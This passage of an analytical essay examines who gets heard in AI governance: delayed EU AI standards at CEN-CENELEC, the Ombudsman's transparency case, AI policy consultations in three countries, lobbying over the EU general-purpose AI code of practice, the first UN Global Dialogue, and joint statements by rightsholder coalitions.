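By autumn 2025 the standards were badly behind schedule. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October and asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive each one for information and final comments before public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC (2025) called the measure exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the Annex III organisations about it.

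Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, reported strong opposition to the decision from many of the specialists involved. Critics argued that it broke the two bodies' own rules.

The boards also decided that if the result of the enquiry is positive, JTC 21 can skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version of the standard, on which work should begin immediately after publication. This may be the more serious change for anyone outside the committee, because the enquiry is the only stage open to everyone, and under this procedure it could stop a standard but not improve it before publication. Suppose a disability charity first sees the draft on human oversight at the enquiry and notices that the warnings it requires are useless to blind operators. Even if every national body agreed with the charity, if they approved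 the draft anyway, the first version would appear without the correction and companies would design their products around it.

There are reasonable arguments for hurrying. Commission officials told the Copenhagen plenary that the delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise, and a small group makes better use of the few experts available. Companies without legal departments suffer most when the rules are unclear. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees also suspected large technology companies of deliberately causing delays to keep the work at the international level. If they were right, a smaller group could prevent this.

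The group's membership therefore matters a great deal. Choosing among experts who are already active favours those with time to take part, much as a federation's working group favours its larger members. Giving the Annex III organisations one or two places would partly correct this, provided they had someone to send.

ETUC's newsletter gives the position of the main drafts in December 2025, two months after the decision.

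| Subject | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | In public enquiry until 22 January 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry planned for 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry planned for 11 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry planned by February 2026 |
| Risk management | Experts working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text |
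| Cybersecurity | Thorough redraft under way after the Commission found shortcomings |
| Datasets | Working draft expected in late 2025 or early 2026, with an appeal for more contributions |
| Bias | Working draft expected in late 2025 or early 2026 |

The drafts on datasets and bias, which relate most closely to discrimination, were among the furthest behind. The quality management standard was the first to be completed, in July 2026, and it did go through a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the delayed standards by the last quarter of 2026.

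The delays have also affected the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules for high-risk AI should apply once companies had the necessary standards and other support, or by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval in June to a package of changes to the AI rules. Under the Commission's original proposal, slow work in the committee could have delayed protection for the people covered by the high-risk rules, though not beyond those final dates. In such a system, an umbrella organisation that holds out for a better text may postpone the protection it wants.

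### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Commission already has similar rules for the expert groups that advise it on legislation.

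The dispute was partly about who is responsible for the standards. When Corporate Europe Observatory was preparing its investigation, the European Commission (2025) told it that the Commission was not responsible for the content that the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". But the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*, that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and had referred to the Commission's detailed monitoring of the process. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that the technical content is a matter for CEN and CENELEC.

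The Commission gave several reasons against opening up the process. In 2024 the Court found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but the Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not yet part of EU law. It added that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. It also said that the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs.

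The last point is a good reason to let those companies take part, but not to hide which experts work for them. As for the commercial argument, a leaked draft might reduce sales of the finished standard, but it is hard to see how a list of experts and their employers would.

In an April 2026 letter titled *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked to meet the Commission to explore what legal means it had to require more openness.

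The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that procedures for designing such measures should be transparent, encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

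Both sides can find something to like in this, but the finding concerns the Commission's conduct. It doesn't establish whether JTC 21 is balanced or whether companies have too much or too little influence there. The suggestions are a fairly indirect remedy, because the Ombudsman can't force the Commission to follow them and the Commission would have to persuade two private organisations.

More openness would help umbrella organisations do their job and help outsiders check on them. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies that cooperate in the work. ETUC's experts can read a draft clause on human oversight, but ETUC can hardly circulate it among warehouse workers and ask whether it would solve the problem. Workers can first read the text at the public enquiry, when most of the decisions have been made. An umbrella organisation that wants to involve its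 constituents earlier has to describe the draft in general terms, which can hide disagreements among them.

CEN and CENELEC could keep their drafts confidential but publish the comments they received after each ballot, along with who submitted each comment and how the working group responded. Readers could then see whether ETUC asked for a manager to approve late changes to shifts and, if it did, whether the experts rejected the idea. The EU may soon have a chance to require something like this. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one, which is also the legal basis for the four Annex III organisations.

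## Government consultations and the EU code of practice

Many governments publish the comments they receive on AI policy, so outsiders can compare what people asked for with what officials did. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) made this comparison for one consultation each in Australia, the United States and Colombia. They chose these countries partly because all three had published the comments, whereas Canada, for example, keeps them private.

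A consultation also lets someone like the Dutch warehouse worker bypass the umbrella organisations and write to the government herself. But she has to hear about the consultation, understand the questions and answer before the deadline. An official then has to decide how much weight to give her reply compared with one from a federation with millions of members.

### Hearing about it in time

Colombia's science ministry gave respondents nine days to comment on its draft AI roadmap, from 29 January to 6 February 2024. It posted about the consultation on social media on 1 February. The ministry had released the draft only two days before the consultation opened. It did not attach the draft to the announcement, and one respondent had trouble finding it.

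The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American federal agency, held a consultation on AI models that anyone can download and run. It published a notice in the government's official journal, and the agency's head announced the consultation at Washington think tanks. People who follow neither were unlikely to hear of it. Respondents had 36 days to answer nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most answered only a few.

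Australia made more effort in 2023. Its industry department gave people two months to respond, published a discussion paper and held a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables, with 549 participants in all. During the consultation, an official report came out on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made people more willing to respond.

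Deadlines also affect whether a federation can consult its members before it replies. Suppose a national union confederation's member unions each give their branches two weeks to comment, then take another two weeks to send their own comments to the confederation. If the confederation needs a further week to write the reply, the process takes 35 days. It could just have met the American deadline by starting on the first day. In Colombia it would have had to send the views its staff already held, and the ministry could not have known that members had not been consulted.

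### Who replied

Australia received 510 submissions and published 447, because the rest were confidential. The United States received 326 and Colombia 73.

| Type of respondent | Australia (447 published) | United States (326) | Colombia (73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Companies | 24% | 9% | 25% |
| Universities and think tanks | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Non-profits | 14% | 5% | 4% |
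| Business and trade associations | 7% | 3% | No separate category |
| Government bodies | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| Other | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The main problem with these consultations is that the people who reply are not a random sample. Aaronson and Moreno object that far less than 1% of each population replied, which is true, but a random sample of 500 Australians would show what the country thinks to within four or five percentage points. Without random sampling, 50,000 replies could be just as unrepresentative as 500.

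The table also depends on how each government asked respondents to identify themselves. Colombia's form collected personal details such as ethnicity, disability and sex, and did not focus on which organisation a respondent belonged to. Aaronson and Moreno found it hard to match comments to people or organisations. A Colombian professor who gave her own opinion probably appears under universities, while an American one could easily appear as an individual. Colombia's private-sector category apparently included unions, so a union's objection to shift software would be in the same row as the employer's defence of it.

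Most umbrella organisations would be among the trade associations or the non-profits. The Australian table includes 30 trade associations and 47 individuals who did not give their names.

### How much one reply counts

Officials who sort replies into such categories still have to decide how much weight to give each reply. Suppose a government asks whether a manager should have to approve late changes to shifts, and 100 replies arrive. Sixty workers say yes and 39 companies say no. A union federation with two million members also says no, because it prefers another remedy. If officials count replies, the result is 60 to 40 in favour. If they count the people each respondent claims to represent, the federation's two million members make the result a no, and the 60 workers' replies don't affect it.

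Counting every reply equally favours groups whose members reply separately. If the federation's 50 member unions each sent a reply as well, the result would become 60 to 90, even though nobody had changed their mind. A company with many subsidiaries could gain the same advantage.

Counting a federation's claimed members has worse problems. The federation may not have asked them for their views, or may have treated their silence as consent. Even if it had polled all two million and 55% had agreed with its position, counting the whole membership would still put 900,000 people on the side they oppose. Many people would also be counted more than once. A worker who belongs to a union and a consumer organisation, and who writes her own letter, could be counted three times, possibly on both sides.

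Many respondents cannot sensibly claim to represent a particular number of people. A company with 10,000 employees does not speak for them, and still less for its customers. An environmental group might speak for a river rather than for people. Any weight that officials gave these replies would be a political decision, even if it looked like a neutral calculation.

Officials could better judge how well a response represents an organisation's members by asking every organisation how many members had answered and how many had disagreed. Members who belong to several organisations could still be counted more than once, and organisations would still be tempted to exaggerate.

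It is better to use a consultation to identify problems than to treat it as a vote. Officials can learn from one reply that shift software ignores nursery hours, and a second reply saying the same adds little. If they want to know how common the problem is, they can survey a random sample of shift workers. In practice, the people or machines summarising several hundred replies still tend to count them, because "most respondents" is a convenient phrase.

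### What officials report back

Australia's government published an interim response in January 2024, more than five months after its consultation closed. The response set out what people had said and what the government intended to do about it. For example, after respondents called for specialist oversight, the government created a temporary expert group to design safeguards for AI. It also answered suggestions from particular respondents, including the American software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual.

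Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation ended. The ministry said citizens' comments had improved the text. It also told Aaronson and Moreno by email that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones. But the final version kept the structure and content of the draft, and the ministry did not identify any change it had made because of a comment.

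In the United States, the head of NTIA said in a speech on 21 March 2024 that the agency had "listened to concerns". He did not say what the concerns were, and people still had six days to send comments. NTIA's final report mentioned that the agency had asked for comments but did not show how they had affected its conclusions.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their replies, but that none was responsive, because none really changed its policies. This seems harsh on Australia, given the expert group. For the other two countries, they show that the governments left no trace of using the comments, which doesn't quite prove that they ignored them. An American official may have read a reply and quietly dropped a bad idea, but nobody outside the agency, including the person who wrote the reply, could know that.

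Official reports can also differ from public opinion in what they emphasise. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports by 18 committees that American states had set up to study AI. The reports emphasised benefits more than risks and tended to discuss risks briefly, although surveys consistently find that most people are more concerned than optimistic about AI. The committees were not summarising consultations, so this is only indirect evidence about what happens to consultation comments. Still, a legislator who relied on such a report would probably underestimate how worried people are.

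Poor feedback may also affect who replies next time. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which only 32% of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. People who expect to be ignored have good reason not to reply, while trade associations pay staff to reply anyway.

### Drafting the EU's code of practice

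The EU did more than ask for comments when it drew up a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models such as those behind ChatGPT that people can use for many tasks. The code sets out how companies that provide these models can comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary. Unlike the technical standards, the code was written by independent experts, who chaired four working groups. The Commission's AI Office organised the process.

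An opening consultation in 2024 drew about 430 submissions, and roughly 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest in drafting the code. The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, carried out shortly before the chairs finished the code.

Participants had unequal access. The AI Office invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported guest list. The other 350 or so organisations took part in working group meetings and crowded plenaries. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the organisers had promised to circulate minutes of the providers' workshops but had not done so.

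In the larger meetings, participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular questions, though it reportedly avoided some of the controversial ones.

Choosing questions this way favours common concerns over narrow ones, as advocacy organisations also tend to do. If 80 organisations were mildly curious about a definition and 15 urgently needed to know how the code would affect disabled people, the question about the definition would be chosen. The AI Office could have reserved a place or two for narrow but urgent questions, as a federation could on its agenda.

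Participants could not easily join forces to get around this, because they did not know who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council, an umbrella organisation of writers' associations, asked for a full list of individual participants but did not receive one. She wrote down every name she saw on the screen and looked the people up afterwards to see whether they were "like-minded or not". Finding allies and sharing work with them is much of what umbrella organisations are for, and it matters most to groups with few staff.

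Participants also had little time. Some deadlines for requesting a speaking slot passed before they had seen the document they would discuss. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without warning. Many civil society groups had one or two people to follow the whole process, so a sudden deadline could make them miss their only chance to comment on a draft.

A consortium of external consultants prepared the meetings by collecting questions, and sources said it also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. All three organisations in the consortium had ties to model providers. Wavestone was a Microsoft partner, Accenture had bought Intellera, and several large technology companies were paying members of the Centre for European Policy Studies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could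 be problematic from a democratic point of view.

Participants did not see how the consultants had condensed their comments, so they couldn't check the summaries for slant. There is no evidence that the consultants slanted any of them. But even an honest summariser has to decide which of several hundred comments make the same point, and can easily lose a point that only one organisation made.

### Discrimination and copyright in the drafts

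The second draft of the code, from December 2024, listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that providers would have to assess and mitigate. Google and Microsoft, using identical wording in confidential papers for EU governments, asked for it to be moved to a list of optional risks. The chairs moved it to that list in the third draft, published in March 2025.

Throughout the drafting, civil society organisations wanted stronger protection of fundamental rights. After the third draft they objected in an open letter to making such measures voluntary, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern". The final code, which the Commission published in July 2025, requires every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks;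 and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, although signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

The chairs had a legal argument for the change. Under the third draft, providers had to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. But both conditions come from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. A small, old model can reject job applicants unfairly, so one could argue that discrimination isn't specific to the most capable models. But the same definition explicitly mentions harm to fundamental rights, and a capable model that millions of people use can discriminate on a scale that a small one can't,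 so the Act allowed either choice.

Earlier drafts of the code would have required "copyright due diligence" on datasets that AI providers obtain from others. Google and Microsoft said this would reverse the burden of proof. BusinessEurope, an umbrella organisation of national business federations, called the copyright chapter "make or break". Writers wanted providers to name every work they had used, because authors can't complain about a company copying their book if they don't know it has.

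The third draft replaced due diligence with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and the final code dropped the measure. The final code was firmer about what models produce. Signatories promise technical safeguards against output that infringes copyright, and they have to forbid infringing uses in their terms. The writers gained these protections but not the list of works, and rightsholders' organisations later objected to the final code in a joint statement.

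As BusinessEurope's role shows, umbrella organisations spoke on more than one side. The groups that belong to it represent technology companies but also publishers and broadcasters, some of which presumably wanted the stricter clause.

### Whether access made the difference

Google told the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Corporate Europe Observatory thinks this was true only superficially. Both had a point, depending on whether one counts organisations or access. Model providers made up less than a tenth of the approved organisations, but they had meetings with the chairs that nobody else could attend.

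The Commission did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's questions before publication, but the arrangement had a legal basis. The AI Act allows the AI Office to invite providers to help draw up a code, and allows civil society, academics and others to support the process. Officials could have invited far fewer organisations. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which civil society was able to take part and the providers got direct access. The chairs also needed to know what was technically possible, and the companies that train the models know this best.

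That justifies separate workshops with providers, but not withholding the minutes. It also doesn't explain why civil society didn't get its own workshop until after the third draft, when, according to van der Geest, officials said only minor changes would be possible.

The matching wording in the lobby papers is the best evidence in the investigation, because it doesn't depend on anonymous sources or on how participants felt about meetings. It proves that the two companies coordinated and got what they asked for on discrimination, but not that the workshops were the reason. The companies had also lobbied national governments, the US government opposed the EU's digital rules, and the Commission had promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The investigation also concentrates on demands that succeeded. It would be fairer to list everything that providers and civil society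 asked for after the second draft and count how much of each list reached the final text.

Even with equal access, providers would still have had more leverage than civil society groups, because a voluntary code has little effect if the companies it is meant for refuse to sign. Meta and Google had both hinted that they might refuse. When Reporters Without Borders walked out, the drafting continued without it. One civil society representative said that the groups that stayed let officials "rubber stamp" the code, but that it might have become even weaker without them. Google and most other large providers signed the final code and Meta refused, so even the companies did not get everything they wanted.

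### The first UN dialogue

In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, after a consultation that drew 1,532 written submissions. The Dialogue is an annual meeting open to all 193 member states, along with companies, academics and civil society. Two ambassadors co-chair the meeting and write a summary, which contains their own observations, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Governments do not negotiate a text. The first co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia.

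Anyone could send the UN a submission until 30 April, but nobody could attend the meeting in a purely personal capacity. Non-governmental groups needed accreditation as well as registration to attend, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, a page from a project that supports civil society in digital policy. The UN registered people as Government, Private Sector, Academia or Others, and included civil society in "Others". The Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil society organisations, had asked the UN not to group civil society with other non-state participants.

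Representatives of more than 1,000 non-governmental organisations, companies and other bodies came. Four donors, including two German political foundations, helped support selected participants from developing countries.

Respondents could choose at most four priorities from a fixed list on the submission form, and had 300 words for each answer, as the reply from the OECD (2026) shows. These limits make replies easier to compare and give a small charity a better chance against a large company than 52 sub-questions would. But they also make it hard for a federation to report a disagreement among its members, since 300 words are barely enough for one position.

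*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions to the UN came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The UN reported priorities separately for each type of respondent. Only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and computing power to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. Reporting them separately was a good choice, because non-governmental replies were much more numerous and a single ranking that weighted every reply equally would probably have hidden what governments wanted.

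A second finding was weaker. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN agency for digital technologies, described a consensus that the process should continue because more than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, had asked for this. The others may well have agreed, but the press release counts their silence as agreement, much as umbrella organisations do when their members are silent.

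The totals also don't show how often the same organisations appear. In April 2026 the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on human rights in the technology industry, was among more than 40 organisations that wrote to the co-chairs about civil society's part in the Dialogue. It also leads another coalition, MAP-AI, with an Indian research centre. According to the Centre for Communication Governance's *Written Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, MAP-AI made its own submission, which drew on meetings around the world. None of this is improper, but someone counting the documents would count the Global Network Initiative at least twice and the many people who attended MAP-AI's meetings as a single submission.

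### What civil society groups said was missing

The April letter asked for clearer formats, money for groups that could not otherwise take part, and more openness about how contributions affect the outcome, according to CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger participation in UN AI governance dialogue*. The last request was reasonable given the record of earlier AI summits. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, had found that those summits had no standard way of receiving and combining contributions, and that organisers increasingly invited civil society to speak but not to help set the agenda. The UN did better in one respect by publishing all the submissions online.

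Five coalitions assessed the meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs but said women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a role, discussion of human rights was uneven, and governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly. They asked the UN to help people from developing countries get visas and to give speakers at least two weeks' notice of panel changes. They also wanted a way to contribute for people who could not travel or who came but did not get to speak.

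Diana Mosquera, who runs an Ecuadorian organisation that takes part in MAP-AI, spoke on one of the panels. In *Participation Doesn't End When the Room Closes* (Mosquera, 2026), she wrote that the richest exchanges often happened at side events. These benefited the people there, but the co-chairs' summary covers the Dialogue itself, so arguments made at side events have no obvious route into it.

The Global South Alliance's April submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), asked for agreed "red lines", meaning uses of AI that governments would treat as unacceptable. The five coalitions kept this demand when they combined their views in July. They listed examples, including mass surveillance with biometric data and social scoring, and asked the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria.

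The other demand did not appear in the same form in the joint report. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked the UN to recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental law under which every country has duties but richer ones have more. The Forum is one of the five coalitions behind the joint report, yet that report does not name the principle. It says instead that developing countries bear a disproportionate share of AI's environmental and social costs. Almost any campaigner can support that complaint, whereas the principle specifies who should pay. The Forum may have willingly given up the wording to get a joint report, or judged that governments would never accept it.

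The UN's website lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the divide between countries, human rights with particular attention to children, and the need for cooperation. The list doesn't include red lines or AI's environmental impact, which the coalitions had also wanted the UN to treat as a core issue. Because the list condenses a longer summary, these omissions are only weak evidence that the summary leaves out the same topics. If some governments opposed red lines, the co-chairs were right to leave them off a list of shared views, but readers would learn more if there were also a list of disagreements.

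A government's preferences can disappear in the same way when it speaks through a group. The Group of 77 and China, which represents more than 130 developing countries, made a joint statement at the Dialogue that did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) points out. Uruguay, a member of the group, called in its own statement for AI "grounded in international human rights law". Such an omission can have other causes, since Japan spoke for itself and did not mention human rights either. But anyone who read only the group's statement would not know what Uruguay wanted, and for members that made no statement of their own, the group's statement is the only one to read.

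## Lobbying coalitions and joint statements

Organisations can also speak together without belonging to the same umbrella organisation. A lobbying coalition is a group of organisations that coordinate their lobbying, often on a single issue, and may have little to do with each other afterwards. *Perceptions of institutional complexity and lobbyists' decisions to join lobbying coalitions* (Barron and Trouille, 2015) describes coalitions ranging from informal, short-term networks to formal alliances that last for years and cover many subjects. Unlike an umbrella organisation, which has statutes, dues and staff, a coalition may have only a mailing list and a shared text.

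Staying out of a joint letter is much easier than leaving an umbrella organisation. An organisation that dislikes a letter just doesn't sign it, but a national confederation that left ETUC would lose everything ETUC does for it.

### How organisations write a joint text

Usually one organisation drafts a joint statement and sends it to likely allies with a deadline. The allies suggest changes, the lead organisation accepts some, and each ally decides whether to sign. An organisation that doesn't reply is left off the list, whereas many umbrella organisations count a member's silence as support. But most signatories are umbrella organisations themselves, and the members they sign for may have said nothing.

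The lead organisation wants as many names as possible, so it has a reason to remove anything that would stop some groups from signing. Suppose 40 organisations share a complaint about a new law. Thirty of them also want payment for their members, which the other ten can't accept. Thirty want a ban on some use of AI, which a different ten can't accept. Only 20 organisations will sign a text with both demands, but all 40 will sign one with neither. An official who receives the version with 40 names can't tell that three-quarters of the signatories supported each of the missing demands.

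A missing name is just as hard to interpret. The organisation may have refused, missed the deadline or never received the draft.

Organisations with enough staff can sign the joint text and also lobby separately. Barron and Trouille interviewed 26 business lobbyists in Brussels and found reasons to do both. Broad European alliances suited the Commission and the Parliament, while narrower coalitions with more national messages suited the Council, which represents the member states' governments. If an organisation can't afford to lobby separately, the joint text may be all that officials read from it.

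### Coalitions and people with several disadvantages

Coalitions might still help the people whom single organisations neglect. In the United States, federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it before finalising it, and organisations often sign comments together. Dwidar (2022), in *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, studied co-signed comments from 2004 to 2014 by organisations representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. She found that organisations used their comments to advocate more for people with more than one disadvantage when they worked in coalitions. The influence of this advocacy varied with how diverse a coalition's members were and how much money they had.

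This can be consistent with Strolovitch's survey, in which organisations reported putting less energy into coalitions on disadvantaged subgroups' issues than into other coalitions. Dwidar compared work in coalitions with other work, whereas Strolovitch compared coalitions on these issues with other coalitions. Suppose a women's organisation spends 200 hours a year lobbying alone, ten of them on problems of low-income women. It spends another 100 hours in coalitions, 20 of them on those problems and 80 on other issues. It then does twice as much work for low-income women in coalitions as it does alone, but puts only a quarter as much effort into coalitions on their problems as into its other coalitions.

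The measures also differ. A public comment is better evidence of what an organisation did than an official's memory, but signing one may have taken almost no effort, as with the Californian letters in Do's count.

It is also hard to know how much of the difference the coalitions caused. Some of it may come from the kind of issue that brings organisations together. A rule that affects low-income Black women, for example, concerns women's, Black and anti-poverty organisations, so it is a natural subject for a joint comment. Joint statements could still be useful to the Dutch warehouse worker, because her union or a women's organisation could draft a letter about shift software and nursery hours and ask the other to sign.

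Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied lobbying on policy issues in five European countries and found that diversity helped coalitions succeed on prominent issues but not on obscure ones. A likely reason is that politicians care about broad support when voters are watching. On an obscure issue, a diverse coalition must still get different organisations to agree, but it gains less from doing so. If this also applies to AI, a broad alliance should help more in a public fight over copyright than in a dispute about a clause in a quality management standard.

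### Forty organisations object to the EU's code

The copyright dispute produced an unusually good set of documents for comparison. Forty organisations published the *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) on 30 July 2025. It concerned the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, its accompanying guidelines, and a template for AI companies to summarise their training data. The signatories included federations of writers, actors, musicians, journalists, book publishers, record companies and film producers. One of them, the European Federation of Journalists, is also a member of ETUC.

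The coalition had already issued a joint statement in March, saying that it could not support the third draft of the code. STM, an association of academic publishers, published it as *Joint statement on the third draft*. Later, 37 of the 40 organisations signed *EU AI Act*, a template email to the member states' ambassadors with a blank for the recipient's title. They proposed leaving the copyright section out of the code for now so that everyone had more time to discuss it.

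Several signatories had also written separately. In February, 15 organisations complained to two EU commissioners about the second draft in *Joint Letter by 15 authors' and performers' organisations* (2025), which the European Writers' Council published. In June, 13 authors' and performers' organisations wrote to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee in *Protecting the rights of creators and artists* (2025). The European Writers' Council's *EWC'S Position on the GPAI Code of Practice and the Template* (2025) appeared five days before the joint statement.

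The organisations behind these three texts all signed in both February and July, though in February the actors signed through their federation's European group. The table compares what they asked for separately with what they signed jointly.

| Subject | Separate statements | Joint statement of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing copyright | The code and template don't let authors enforce their rights | Kept |
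| Favouring AI companies | The drafting favoured the companies it was meant to regulate | Kept |
| Training data | The template should require documentation of individual titles | Softened: the template won't give "sufficient" transparency about most works |
| Member states | They should improve the code and template or object to them | Softened: they should challenge the "unsatisfactory process" |
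| Payment | Authors and performers should receive fair pay when they authorise a use | Omitted |
| Consent | Authors and performers should give explicit permission in advance | Omitted, apart from a complaint about "unlicensed use" |
| Text and data mining | It is doubtful that the exception covers training generative AI | Omitted |
| Pirate websites | The code should exclude all of them, not just those on a "commercial scale" | Omitted |
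| Improvements in the code | Firmer wording, and safeguards against output that infringes copyright | Omitted |

The text and data mining exception in the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the rightsholder has opted out. AI companies rely on it for training, but many authors' organisations think legislators never meant it to cover AI training.

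The joint statement was at least as harsh as the separate ones. Its signatories called the outcome a "betrayal" and said the creative sectors were being "sold out". They were all angry with the Commission, but the joint statement left out most of their more specific demands. It mentioned payment only at the end, in some signatories' descriptions of themselves.

### Reasons for leaving things out

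None of this proves that anyone blocked a demand. The statement was short and covered three documents under the AI Act. The Act requires companies to have a copyright policy and summarise their training data, but it doesn't set rates of pay. The signatories could reasonably have left payment and the scope of the exception for the separate debate on copyright law. They also had little time, since the Commission's AI Office presented the template on 24 July, six days before the joint statement.

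The writers' federation published its position the day after the template appeared. It couldn't consult all 53 of its member organisations overnight, but it didn't have to start from nothing, because three of its officers had taken part in all four of the code's working groups and many of its objections were already months old.

The July statement's focus on the code doesn't fully explain why it omits payment, though. The February letter was also about the code, and in it the 15 organisations called fair remuneration "essential" when authors and performers authorise a use. This was easy to agree on without publishers and producers, who might have to share the money. Only the drafts and emails would show whether publishers and producers objected to it in July.

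Three organisations signed in February but not in June, which is another clue, though an easy one to overinterpret. They are AEPO-ARTIS for performers, European Visual Artists, and the Society of Audiovisual Authors, all federations of collecting societies, which license the work of many creators together and share out the income. The June signatories rejected the idea that "third entities" could authorise AI training on behalf of authors and performers, unless those creators had "expressly and knowingly" transferred that right.

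A collecting society might well dislike that sentence, although the sentence allows for societies whose members have knowingly given them the right. The three federations may have stayed out for some other reason, or never received the letter.

Officials who read all the texts missed much less than those who read only the last one. The Parliament's committee, for example, had the June letter's demands on consent and pay. Writing separately therefore makes up for what a joint text leaves out, but it requires staff. The writers' federation also joined human rights groups in a further letter on 4 July, asking the Commission to restore public transparency in the code, as the European Writers' Council reported in *EWC and European Human and Civil Rights Organisations urge Commissioner Virkkunen* (2025). A federation with one employee could hardly have done all this work.

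A coalition could make the remedy easier by publishing a common text followed by optional demands, each with its own list of supporters. In the invented example, the official would see 40 names under the complaint and 30 under each demand. Some signatories would object to showing AI companies where they disagree with each other, which is fair if they expect to negotiate with those companies.

### Who gives permission and who gets paid

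The signatories all objected to AI companies using creative work without a licence, but they had less reason to agree about who should grant it. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, observed that publishers, producers and collecting societies were sending creators new contracts and competing for the right to license AI training (ECS, 2025). The International Federation of Musicians had already argued in June 2024 that nobody should assume a performer who transfers rights to a producer has also transferred the right to authorise AI use (FIM, 2024). It wanted performers to be able to object individually.

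The differences became clearer when the Parliament drew up a report on copyright and generative AI, which is not legally binding. The legal affairs committee adopted it in January 2026 and called for voluntary collective licensing in each sector. The full Parliament followed on 10 March, by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions, according to Cineuropa's *The European Parliament sends a clear message*. Four of the July signatories responded as follows:

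- Authors' societies welcomed the committee's call for new EU legislation, in GESAC's *European Parliament's Committee calls for legislative intervention to protect authors' rights* (2026).
- Independent record companies wanted voluntary licensing and contractual freedom. IMPALA (2026) urged the EU to apply its current copyright rules "rather than look to open it up".
- Book publishers stressed the right to refuse a licence and opposed any mandatory licensing model, in the Federation of European Publishers' *Creative sectors need less good sentiments and more enforcement against generative AI*.
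- Performers' collecting societies wanted a new right to payment, which the societies themselves would administer. This was the demand in AEPO-ARTIS's *Performers call upon the EU institutions to guarantee performers fair remuneration* (2026).

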